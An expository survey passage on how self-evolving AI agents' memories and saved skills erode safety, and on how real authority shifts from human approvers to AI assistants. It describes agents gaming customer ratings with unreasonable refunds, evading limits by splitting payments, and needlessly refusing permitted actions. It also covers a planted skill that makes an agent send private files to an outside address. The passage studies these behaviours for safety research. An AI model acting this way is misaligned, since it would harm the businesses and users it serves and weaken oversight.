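None of these studies let an agent learn from one task to the next. An agent can learn something about its limits each time a gate refuses one of its proposals. An agent that learns from refusals should make fewer proposals that get refused. Qin and colleagues tested whether this learning carries over to forbidden actions that the agent has not yet tried.

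Three small models played the role of a robot that chooses an action for each task, with some actions forbidden. After a series of refusals, each model had to state the principle behind them in one sentence. Qwen's principle began, "Avoid performing actions that could cause harm or violate safety protocols". The model then consulted its principle on new tasks, where the forbidden actions had names it had never seen.

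A lower rate of forbidden proposals could mean only that any stern sentence makes a model more careful. To try to rule this out, the researchers added two controls. The first kept the same refused actions but shuffled the reasons, so that each refusal had the wrong one. In the second, the model consulted a principle drawn from a different family of forbidden actions.

| What the model consulted | Mistral: forbidden proposals | Qwen: forbidden proposals | Phi: forbidden proposals |
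|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 43% | 55% |
| A principle from its own refusals | 0% | 26% | 43% |
| A principle from shuffled refusals | 0% | 22% | 28% |
| A principle from a different family | 14% | 29% | 43% |
| A rule written by a person | 0% | 29% | 43% |

All three models made fewer forbidden proposals with their own principle than with no principle. But the shuffled version worked equally well for Mistral and better for the other two. If the models had understood why the gate refused each action, shuffling the reasons should have made the principle less effective, as Qin and colleagues had predicted. They conclude that the models learned to avoid the general kinds of action that the gate had refused.

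Even that conclusion is tentative, because the statistical comparison covers only seven new tasks per model. A task-by-task comparison between having a principle and having nothing gives p values of 0.25 for Mistral and 0.50 for the other two models. A p value of 0.25 means chance alone would produce a difference at least this large one time in four. Each model attempted each task five times, and counting every attempt separately makes the results look much stronger. But five attempts at one task are not independent, and Qin and colleagues rightly give those figures little weight.

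A follow-up tested whether the caution was selective. It paired forbidden actions with permitted ones that looked similar, such as reading a secret key and reading a public settings file. With its principle, Mistral chose the forbidden action in 11% of cases, down from 86% with no memory. It also needlessly refused 26% of the permitted actions, whereas a general reminder to be careful caused no needless refusals. In the shop, an assistant whose $80 and $95 refunds were refused might start sending $45 refunds to the manager too, which would be safe but would lose some of the time the shop wanted to save.

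The results also changed with the setting. On software tasks, Mistral's principle reduced forbidden proposals from 14% to zero, while the shuffled version made no difference. This was the opposite of what happened with the robot. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, made no mistakes of either kind in the follow-up, with or without a principle. The test was evidently too easy for them, so it can't show whether they would learn from refusals on harder tasks.

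An agent might also learn from refusals how to get around the gate. An assistant that has seen the gate refuse $80 and accept $50 knows roughly where the threshold lies, and could use that knowledge either to stay under the limit or to evade it by splitting a larger payment into smaller ones. The robot experiment couldn't detect learned evasion because the models chose from a fixed set of actions and couldn't invent workarounds. Under the conservation theorem, a mistaken principle still cannot loosen the gate itself.

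### Learning from success

Most of the assistant's experience will consist of tasks that went well. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience like this can affect safety. They let agents build up memories from only harmless tasks, on websites and in simulated households, then measured how many harmful tasks the agents would carry out. The models' weights never changed, so any difference had to come from the memories.

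All seven models became less safe on all three tests. On a test of harmful web-browsing tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% without memories and 50% with them, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from 17% to 23%. Long prompts can impair a model's judgement whatever they contain, so a second version of the test replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38%, almost the same as without memories, so the content of the memories was responsible for the increase.

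Zhao and colleagues examined the cases that had turned unsafe and found that most of the memories involved were procedures for completing a task. A record of a finished task describes how to proceed but rarely when to stop. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless. In agents that kept learning as they worked, most of the decline in safety came early, and no model returned to its original level.

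The team also let agents gather experience from a mixture of harmless and harmful tasks. Agents that stored their refusals became safer but also began to refuse harmless requests, much as Mistral had. The safety gain is a reason for the shop to keep declined claims in the assistant's memory alongside paid ones, though nobody yet knows what mixture would make the assistant careful without it refusing too often.

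Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had earlier found an even larger effect. Their coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and wrote down the strategies that worked. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. It did not succeed at everything it stopped refusing, but its rate of successful harmful responses rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

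Another of their experiments closely resembles the refund assistant. A simulated customer service agent handled 100 rounds of customers and remembered each customer's rating. Its behaviour was stable until some point between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and by round 60 its rate of unsafe decisions had jumped.

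This was one model in one simulation, with ten test questions at each check, so the exact round isn't reliable. But the mechanism is plausible and doesn't depend on the supplier's training. The agent treated customers' ratings as a reward, although no developer had trained it to do so at that stage. Every refund it gave away could have been under $50. The timing also matters for how a shop monitors its assistant. When Shao and colleagues tracked models that retrained their own weights, safety declined gradually over 200 steps, so monthly tests would have a fair chance of catching the decline. But if one generous refund turns into a habit, it could cause weeks of damage between tests.

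To see how easily other models pick up such habits, the team wrote sets of memories by hand for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each set, a shortcut had earned good feedback but was wrong for the new case. Seven leading models of the time took an unsafe action in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none when they had no memories. Because the memories were designed to mislead, this result measures how susceptible the models were, not how often they would act unsafely in practice.

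A simple remedy, telling the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide each case independently, reduced the 71.8% to 51.4%. It also raised the coding agent's refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

### How a saved skill carries harm forward

An agent that remembers one case must still work out what to do in the next, whereas a skill already contains the procedure. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a skill can lead an agent to repeat a harmful action long after the original request. A user asks a coding agent to add a small script that automatically sends private configuration files to a team address, and to save this as the standard setup. Many tasks later, someone in a new session asks only for the standard scripts. The agent finds and follows the skill, installing a script that sends private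 files to an outside address. Without the skill, it would have handled the same request safely.

Three steps have to happen before a skill does this kind of damage:

1. Write: the agent saves a procedure that includes the unsafe action.
2. Retrieve: in a later task, the agent finds that skill and loads it.
3. Execute: the agent follows the unsafe part.

Blocking any one of these steps prevents the harm. To observe each step separately, the researchers built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. In each sequence, groups of three malicious tasks alternate with groups of three related but harmless ones. The last three tasks are harmless and run in a new session. After every task, the researchers deleted the files and the conversation and kept only the library of skills, so any later change in behaviour had to come through the library.

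The study covered 21 combinations of four agents and several methods for turning past work into skills, all using the same underlying model, MiniMax-M2.7. Every combination wrote at least one unsafe skill, 19 retrieved one in a new session, and 15 went on to cause harm there.

The methods failed at different steps. EvoSkill led to harm in 25% to 31% of new-session tasks on every agent, while SkillOpt led to none. Yet on the agent OpenClaw, SkillOpt wrote unsafe skills that were more general than any other method's, but the agent never retrieved them. An operator who tested only the agent's behaviour would have found nothing wrong. A later change to how the agent searches its library could bring those skills into use.

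A library's usefulness is a poor guide to its safety. In 12 of the 15 harmful combinations, agents with the library finished more of the new session's harmless tasks than agents without one. A shop that judged its assistant by how many cases it closed would have no reason to drop the skills.

The 15 out of 21 result comes from deliberately malicious exposure. An attacker supplied nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence, and the researchers kept only attack patterns that had already produced an unsafe skill or a harmful result in trials. The result therefore shows that the weakness is widespread, but it doesn't measure how often the weakness would cause trouble in normal use. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

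Zhao and colleagues found that harmless experience makes agents less safe, but they tested their agents on harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues used harmless ones. Both results can be true if ordinary experience makes an agent more willing to do harm when asked, but usually only a bad example makes it do harm unprompted.

A few bad examples may be enough to increase harm. In two of the combinations, harm in the new session rose from 16.0% to 35.3% after the first three malicious tasks, and reached only 41.3% after all nine. The starting figure is surprisingly high next to the 1.5% average for harmless tasks, so the early jump is probably more informative than the exact levels. A shop can't avoid a few bad examples, since it will receive fraudulent claims every month. Each claim that succeeds gives the assistant a record of a satisfied customer and a procedure that worked.

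### Cleaning the library

Mao and colleagues also developed a defence, SafeEvolve, which acts when the agent writes a skill and again when it looks for one. At the writing stage, one component scores the risk of a proposed skill and flags the unsafe passages. A second component may delete those passages or narrow a rule, but may not add anything. The edited version replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. When the agent searches the library, SafeEvolve ranks skills by how useful and how risky they have been. If a task ends in harm, SafeEvolve records a mark against every skill the agent had loaded for it, and it retires skills with too many marks.

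The team tested it on OpenClaw with two methods of writing skills, alongside simpler defences. The table gives the results for the new session.

| Defence | Tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill | Tasks that caused harm | Harmless tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| The same controls, judging only usefulness | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
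| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve reduced harm from 21.3% to 4.0%, the lowest figure in the table, but its agents also finished the fewest tasks. SafeEvolve-UP, a variant that tests each edited skill on harmless tasks before accepting it, recovered most of that loss.

Each percentage comes from only 150 tasks, so SafeEvolve's 4.0% is six harmful tasks and SecureClaw's 4.7% is seven. SecureClaw is an existing security add-on that uses fixed rules, and agents using it finished nearly 50% more tasks than those using SafeEvolve. On these results alone, a shop would have little reason to prefer SafeEvolve. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is that its agents rarely retrieved an unsafe skill, which could matter more over a year than over three tasks.

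Retiring skills seems to account for many of the harmless tasks that agents left unfinished. With retirement switched off, agents finished 60.7% of the harmless tasks and caused harm in 5.3%. Retirement therefore prevented about two harmful tasks out of 150 but left 30 harmless ones unfinished. That tradeoff seems poor for an assistant that pays small refunds, though an operator whose agent handles medical records might accept it.

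None of the defences did much to stop agents from doing what the attacker wanted during the malicious tasks. Agents did so in 70.4% of those tasks with no defence and in 66.0% with SafeEvolve. Cleaning the library can prevent an agent from repeating a bad refund, but the first one goes through unless a gate or a person stops it.

### Overstepping without wider permissions

Most of these experiments measure what agents do with permissions they already have. The agent that installed the harmful script could already write scripts and send files, and the service agent could already grant refunds. Experience changed how they used those permissions but did not widen them. An agent that widens its own permissions is a different problem and needs a different remedy. If the shop's assistant has learned to pay every $45 claim, the shop needs to correct its memory or lower the limit. If the assistant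 has raised the limit itself, the protection around the payment rules has failed, and correcting the assistant's memory won't repair it.

AuthorizationBench complicates the distinction because its limits exist only in words. Emily's request did not authorize the agent to delete emails, but her software let it do so, and it did. Someone who checked only the software's settings would miss this violation, though it would be obvious to Emily. A gate can prevent this only if someone translates the request into a rule that the gate can apply, such as permission to read the inbox but not to change it.

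There is much less evidence on whether experience makes agents try to widen their permissions. The software tasks in Qin and colleagues' study come closest to testing this, since the forbidden options included expanding the agent's own access rights and editing the file that sets its policy. With no memory of refusals, the three small models chose forbidden options between 4% and 14% of the time. But those rates also include other shortcuts, such as reading a password, so we can't tell from them how often the models tried to gain more authority. To test the shop's main worry, researchers would give an agent months of experience under a fixed limit, leave it a way to change that limit, and count how often it did so.

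Saved experience can also gain influence without any change in permissions, as when the assistant turns its note about the courier into a skill for paying claims. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* therefore separates permission to store something from authority to act on it. Success in one task may justify keeping a record of it, but doesn't by itself authorise a general rule. Suppose the manager approves an $80 refund for a lamp that arrived broken, and the assistant saves a skill for refunding broken lamps. For lamps over $50, the gate still sends each case to the manager, so the skill affects only the drafts. For cheaper lamps, the assistant can now pay refunds based on one decision the manager made about a different customer. The $50 limit permits this, but the shop set that limit before the assistant had the skill. Zhang and Zhang argue that some changes to an agent should suspend an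 old grant until someone renews it, even when every action stays within the limit.

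## How better recommendations transfer real authority

As the assistant's drafts of larger refunds improve, the manager finds fewer mistakes and approves more of the drafts after a quick look. By December the assistant has more real authority over these refunds than it had in January, although the manager still has the formal right to decide them.

### Why the better informed side decides

In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority can pass to a subordinate even if everyone behaves sensibly. A superior and a subordinate have to choose between projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. At least one project would do serious damage, so neither person wants to choose without information. The superior picks the best project if she has investigated, and otherwise approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because the proposal is probably worth something and the alternative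 is to do nothing.

Suppose the manager knows enough to judge half of the large claims independently, and the assistant has worked out 80% of them. If the manager's ability to judge a claim is unrelated to whether the assistant has worked it out, the assistant decides 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the large claims. If a busy season leaves the manager able to judge only 10%, the assistant decides 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

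Superiors investigate less when they oversee many people or when a decision is urgent. They also investigate less when the subordinate's pay depends on results, because they have less reason to check someone who shares their goals. Good accuracy figures for the assistant could also lead the manager to investigate less. Superiors also have less influence when they get involved late. Aghion and Tirole note that outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished thesis usually have to accept it, and a manager who first sees a claim with a complete draft attached is in a similar position.

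With human subordinates, this loss of control has a benefit. People put more work into proposals when they don't expect a superior to overrule them, and Aghion and Tirole show that a firm can do best by keeping its superiors overloaded. That argument doesn't apply to the refund assistant, which works equally hard on every draft, so overloading its manager only saves the manager's time.

Counting how often the shop's manager overrules the assistant may not reliably show how much real authority the assistant has. Aghion and Tirole warn that such counts miss the proposals a subordinate holds back because they would be overruled. A low count could mean that the assistant has learned what the manager wants, which leaves the manager in charge, or that the manager has stopped reading the assistant's proposals.

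### A manager who keeps the final say

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt this model to an organisation that has both a human decision-maker and an AI. In the shop's case, each large claim could end in a refund, a replacement, a part payment or a refusal, and at first nobody knows which is best. The model uses these quantities:

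- E is the AI's reliability, the chance that it works out a given case. When it does, it recommends the best option for the shop.
- e is the manager's effort, measured as the chance that the manager works out the case. Effort has a personal cost, g(e).
- B is what the shop gains from its best option, and b is what the manager gains from the manager's own favourite.
- α is the share of B that the shop still gets if the manager's favourite goes ahead.
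- β is the share of b that the manager still gets if the shop's best option goes ahead.

If the shop and the manager want exactly the same thing, α and β are both 1. The manager knows how reliable the AI is, but has to choose a level of effort before finding out whether it has an answer in a particular case. Each case then ends in one of three ways:

1. With probability e, the manager works out the case and picks the manager's favourite option.
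2. With probability (1 − e)E, only the AI works it out, and the manager accepts its recommendation.
3. With probability (1 − e)(1 − E), neither does. The claim stays unresolved, and nobody gains anything.

The manager's expected payoff is therefore:

eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

A little more effort gains the manager b in a few more cases. But in some of those cases the AI would have supplied an answer worth βb anyway, so on average the gain is only b − Eβb. The manager stops where this equals the cost of a little more effort, g′(e):

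(1 − Eβ)b = g′(e)

As E rises, the left side shrinks, so the manager does less. The manager also does less as β rises, because there is less reason to work when the recommendations are already agreeable.

For example, let g(e) = e²/2, so g′(e) = e, and let b = B = 1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.8. The manager's effort is then e = 1 − 0.8E, and the shop's payoff is 0.9e + (1 − e)E.

| | No AI | E = 0.5 | E = 0.9 |
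|---|---|---|---|
| Cases decided by the manager's own finding | 100% | 60% | 28% |
| Cases decided by the AI's recommendation | 0% | 20% | 65% |
| Unresolved cases | 0% | 20% | 7% |
| Shop's payoff | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Manager's payoff, after the cost of effort | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The manager has the final say in every column. But if the assistant's reliability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 over the year, the share of cases it decides more than triples, even though its permissions stay the same.

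At E = 0.5, the shop does worse than it would without the AI, because the manager leaves 40% of cases to the assistant and the assistant works out only half of them. In this example, the shop gains from the AI only once E exceeds α, but the manager gains from the start by saving effort. A manager may therefore sincerely recommend an assistant that is costing the shop money.

The shop's loss depends on a cost function that is generous to the manager, who works out every case when there is no AI. Athey and colleagues' general model rules this out by making complete certainty require prohibitive effort. Doubling the cost function to g(e) = e² means the manager decides 50% of cases with no AI, 30% at E = 0.5 and 14% at E = 0.9. The shop's payoff then rises throughout, from 0.45 to 0.62 to 0.90. Real authority moves to the AI under both cost functions, but whether the shop loses depends on how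 well the manager did the job without AI.

The manager's effort also depends on how capable they believe the assistant is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines what happens when workers misjudge an AI's capability. In the first version of the example, a manager who believes that E is 0.9 when it is really 0.5 puts in an effort of 0.28 instead of 0.6, and the shop's payoff drops from 0.74 to 0.61. Effort may also fall abruptly. In one version of the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people work at full effort until the AI's reliability passes a threshold, then cut back, and productivity falls. If the manager behaved this way, there might be no warning before the drop.

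Formal authority still matters here because keeping the right to decide gives the manager a reason to keep working cases out. If the shop gave the AI the final say, the AI would overrule the manager whenever the AI had an answer, and the manager's effort would fall further, to 1 − E. The manager would then decide 25% of cases at E = 0.5 and only 1% at E = 0.9.

### Paying people to keep checking

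Athey and colleagues reach the odd conclusion that if a manager's effort responds strongly to the quality of the AI, an organisation may do best by choosing a less reliable AI than it could have, to keep the manager working. It may even choose one that recommends options the manager particularly dislikes, so that the manager works harder to avoid them. Few shops would buy such an assistant, and paying the manager to check its drafts seems more natural.

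*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that getting people to check an AI's drafts becomes ever more expensive as the drafts improve, if pay depends only on accuracy. A manager who approves everything unread still earns the bonus whenever the draft is right, so checking affects the bonus only when the draft is wrong. Suppose a check takes effort that the manager values at $1 and always catches a mistake. If one draft in ten is wrong, a bonus of $10 for each correct decision makes checking worthwhile. If one in a thousand is wrong, the bonus has to be $1,000. For small refunds it would be cheaper to accept the rare mistake, but an organisation can't do that if a single mistake could be disastrous.

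The shop could instead reward the act of checking, an option that *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) considers. It would then have to distinguish real checking from activity that only looks like it. This is hard because people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described staying active in an exchange with an AI without necessarily thinking about its content.

### Choosing what the manager sees

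A manager can also lose real authority while working as hard as ever. Suppose a lamp arrives with a cracked shade, and the draft offers only a full refund or a refusal. The manager reads the file carefully and picks the refund. A new shade would have cost the shop less and pleased the customer more, but the draft didn't mention it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that authority often begins before any final decision, when a system defines what the decision is about, for example by turning a person's merit into a score.

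An assistant that chooses the evidence can influence a decision as much as one that chooses the options. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, cites a result by the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow that applies even when the decision-maker knows exactly how the adviser selects information. Suppose that 60 of every 100 large claims are genuine, and that the manager approves a claim only if it is at least 75% likely to be genuine. With all the facts, the manager would approve 60. Now suppose the manager sees only the assistant's label, which is "recommended" for all 60 genuine claims and 20 of the false ones, and "doubtful" for the other 20. A recommended claim is 75% likely to be genuine, so the manager approves all 80 and the shop pays 20 false claims, even though the manager has reasoned correctly.

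Zheng and colleagues regard approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and in practice override or escalate the recommendation. They add that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved joint decisions.

Some of the authority the manager loses may go to the company that supplies the model. Park points out that suppliers train their models towards certain values before anyone else uses them, and that customers can write prompts but can't undo that training. Park tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and compared Meta's Llama before and after this training, in 20 scenarios with two options each. The training made Llama much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were about as rigid or more so, but the evidence that training caused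 their rigidity is only indirect. In a ranking task, the training also changed whose interests Llama put first.

Some of this rigidity is deliberate, since it also prevents harmful recommendations. But a shop that wants to be more generous to elderly customers may find that its assistant keeps recommending what it did before. On Park's measure, a model's behaviour has to shift about three times as much to reverse a recommendation it makes 99% of the time as to reverse one it makes 90% of the time.

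### Recommendations that are costly to reject

A manager who has all the evidence and disagrees with the assistant may still follow its recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who suffers more personally from a mistake if it went against a recommendation. A judge might face public anger for releasing a defendant an algorithm rated as high-risk, and a doctor might fear the consequences of skipping a test the software advised. People may also feel a loss more keenly when they compare it with what the machine suggested.

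In the shop, let r be the cost of refusing a genuine claim, w the cost of paying a false one, and d the extra penalty for the manager if they go against the assistant's advice and are wrong. The manager uses the recommendation to help estimate the chance that a claim is false, and pays if that chance is low enough. Suppose r and w are $50 each, and d is as bad for the manager as losing $100, perhaps because it means an unpleasant meeting with head office.

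| Recommendation | Pay if the chance that the claim is false is at most | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| None, or no price for rejecting it | r / (r + w) | 50% |
| Refuse | r / (r + w + d) | 25% |
| Pay | (r + d) / (r + w + d) | 75% |

When the manager puts the chance between 25% and 75%, the manager follows the recommendation either way. At 40%, for example, the shop would want the claim paid, but the manager refuses it if the system recommends refusal. The manager also pays a claim at 60% if the system recommends payment. The shop then loses the benefit of what the manager knew, such as how the customer sounded on the phone.

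The burden d depends on the shop's rules as well as the manager's temperament. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts an organisation where staff can question a system's recommendations with one where the same recommendations are defaults that staff must justify overriding. The system has far more authority in the second organisation, even if the staff distrust it. A shop makes its assistant harder to overrule if it requires a written reason for rejecting a draft but not for approving one. If the manager had to answer equally for every mistake, whatever the assistant had recommended, the threshold in this example would return to 50%.

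McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation, because in borderline cases a recommendation carries little information but can still sway the decision. For those claims, the assistant could attach the evidence without recommending anything. The manager would lose a little information but be free to use everything else.

### Advice that stops people looking further

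In Athey and colleagues' model, people choose their effort before they hear from the AI. A manager who reads the AI's draft first can instead decide, case by case, whether to look further. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study this second order in *Does AI Help or Harm?*. They assume people understand the advice perfectly and respond rationally, and they measure the quality of the final decision separately from the effort behind it.

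In their main example, a clinician decides whether to treat a patient:

| Patient's condition | Share of patients | Value of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 30% | +1 |
| Treatment would do harm | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | +3 |

Without AI, the clinician finds testing worthwhile and treats about 23% of patients. The average value of the decisions is 0.364, or 0.120 after subtracting the cost of testing. If an AI identifies every severe case without error, the odds are two to one that treatment would harm any other patient, and further tests no longer seem worth their cost, so the clinician stops testing and treats only the severe 10%. The average value of the decisions falls from 0.364 to 0.300, a drop of 17.6%, because the low-risk patients whom treatment would have helped all go untreated.

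The clinician is better off, since the result after costs has risen from 0.120 to 0.300. If the tests cost the hospital money, the hospital may be better off too. But if the tests mainly take up the clinician's own time and attention, the clinician saves time and the patients are worse off. The advice was never wrong, so an audit of its accuracy wouldn't find the problem. Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations also track what people do after receiving advice, such as which records they open and which tests they order.

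In Chen and colleagues' model, this harm needs at least three possible states of the world. With only two, such as a claim that is either genuine or false, they prove that advice never makes decisions worse on average. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* concludes that advice can make decisions worse even with two states, because it models checking differently. In Dell'Acqua's model, a check takes a fixed amount of effort and always reveals the truth, like a phone call to the courier. If the assistant makes the manager 95% sure, the manager skips the call and is wrong 5% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' model, people look at more evidence until they are sure enough. If the manager would have stopped at 90%, advice that raises this to 95% can only help. Shops probably have both kinds of check.

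Chen and colleagues show that, wherever advice can do harm, there is a way to make it steadily more informative that first worsens decisions and then improves them. A small improvement may stop people from searching before the advice is good enough to replace what they would have found.

### The case for deferring

Real authority can also move to whoever makes the better decisions. A manager who follows an assistant that is right more often is acting sensibly. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* said they deliberately adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. Two experiments help show what the shop gains or loses when people defer.

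Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge job applicants' mathematical ability from their applications. Some had no AI. The others had a conventional prediction algorithm that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was. Recruiters with the 85% algorithm spent less time on each application and judged less accurately than those with the 75% one. The difference in accuracy was statistically clear on a ten-point scale that included the recruiters' confidence, but not on a simple count of right and wrong decisions. Recruiters with any of the algorithms still did better on average than recruiters with none, and the shop's alternative is often to have no assistant.

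Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found instead that people deferred too little to the AI. Participants judged whether statements were true after seeing a probability from the language model GPT-4o. When the AI was confident, people who saw its assessment were less accurate than the AI alone, mostly because they overrated what they knew themselves. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this barely reduced the quality of their own information. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest. Seeing the AI's assessment hardly helped people on those remaining cases.

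In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, the best arrangement would still send some cases to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. They calculated this from their original participants' behaviour, without a new experiment. Their task also involved statements whose truth people can look up, whereas a refund decision may depend on what a regular customer told the manager last week. Still, on a task like theirs, a person who insists on using their own judgment will mostly add errors.

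*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) shows that requiring a human in the loop can produce worse decisions than having no human at all when the human's aims differ from the organisation's. The paper considers an organisation that can either act on an algorithm's prediction or pass the case to a person who knows more. Passing it on helps only if the person could make either decision depending on what they know, and the organisation would agree with each decision if it knew the same facts. Passing claims to a manager who approves all of them to avoid arguments therefore doesn't help, however much the manager knows about the customers.

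The argument for deferring is therefore strong when the AI is more accurate, pursues the right aim, and has most of the relevant information. But a manager who has deferred for a long time may no longer be able to tell whether these conditions hold.

### When the transfer does harm

A second opinion is most useful when it goes wrong in different cases from the first. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the assessments of people working without AI were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). Suppose the assistant gets one draft in ten wrong, and a manager who reads the original records misses a fifth of those mistakes. The shop then makes the wrong decision in 2% of cases. If the manager reads only the assistant's summary, which leaves out the same facts as the draft, the figure could be close to 10%. A hundred branches that use the same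 assistant may also all misjudge the same kind of claim in the same week. Zheng and colleagues raise a similar concern about research teams whose questions and methods converge because they rely on similar models.

An AI's misaligned aims do more damage as it becomes more capable. Athey and colleagues' basic model assumes that a working AI always recommends the best option for the shop. Suppose instead that its recommendations suit the manager as well as before but are worth only half as much to the shop, perhaps because its supplier trained it to win approval. At E = 0.9, the manager still puts in an effort of 0.28. The shop's payoff is 0.58 instead of 0.90, but the manager has no personal reason to notice the difference.

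People who defer can also lose the skill to take over again. Dell'Acqua cites earlier work by Beane as evidence that people's skills can deteriorate when they delegate too much. In the worked example, a shop that switches off its assistant goes back to a payoff of 0.90 if the manager is as capable as before, but only 0.45 if lack of practice has doubled the cost of effort. The manager still has the right to overrule the assistant, but using that right has become much harder, and the shop may not discover this until the assistant fails.

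Even when the decisions are good, the person who answers for them may no longer control them. Zheng and colleagues warn that an approver may be held responsible for outcomes they had no meaningful way to influence. Park describes a similar problem among more senior managers, who answer for recommendations shaped by the supplier's choices. Aghion and Tirole report that some legal scholars think liability should depend partly on real authority, so a director who oversees only a few activities should be more liable than one who oversees many. By that standard, a manager with three hundred drafts to clear before lunch would bear less of the blame for a bad refund, and the shop would have to explain why it set that workload.

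## How people approve actions and widen permissions

In Athey and colleagues' model, a manager puts in less effort as the assistant improves. The best evidence on what people actually do comes from coding agents, which request approval far more often than a refund assistant would. A programmer who uses Claude Code in its manual mode gets a prompt whenever the agent tries to run a command that no rule permits, and may answer dozens or even hundreds of prompts a day.

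### Approving almost everything

Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole job, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many users approve commands by reflex. The 97% doesn't prove this, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. Testing whether people notice bad commands requires planting some.

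Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a clearly dangerous command when asked to approve it. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated classifier, a language model that reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

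Even early in a session, testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and after 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%. Fatigue probably explains part of that drop, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

Adding a person after the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers refused just six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

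The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and people may watch an agent more closely when it is working on their own files. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it reported the results in an announcement that the classifier would become the default. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to ordinary work. But real users would have to be more than six times as alert as these testers to match the classifier.

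Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

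### From single approvals to standing permission

Users who tire of the prompts can widen the agent's permissions. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, a prompt may let the user approve an action and tell the agent not to ask again. If a user does this when the agent wants to run a project's tests, Claude Code saves a rule that permits the test command, with any options, in all future sessions on that project.

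Users also write rules themselves. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a standing rule that let the agent run at least some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it is given, so an agent that may run Python can do almost anything by writing a program to do it. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. In the first case, nearly all users with rules had allowed the agent to do almost anything, and in the second, about half had.

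Many of these users probably just wanted to stop answering questions about harmless scripts. The manager might do something similar by ticking a box marked "always allow refunds for late parcels" without noticing that it sets no maximum. Other users knowingly give up the checks. 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

People also grant more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, a figure that rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

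Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by watching it work and stepping in when needed. The news site The Decoder reported, however, that they don't intervene much more often than new users. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). They were evidently paying attention to the quality of the work, but they might still miss a dangerous command. Some of the increase in interruptions may also occur because users who no longer approve every step have more need to interrupt.

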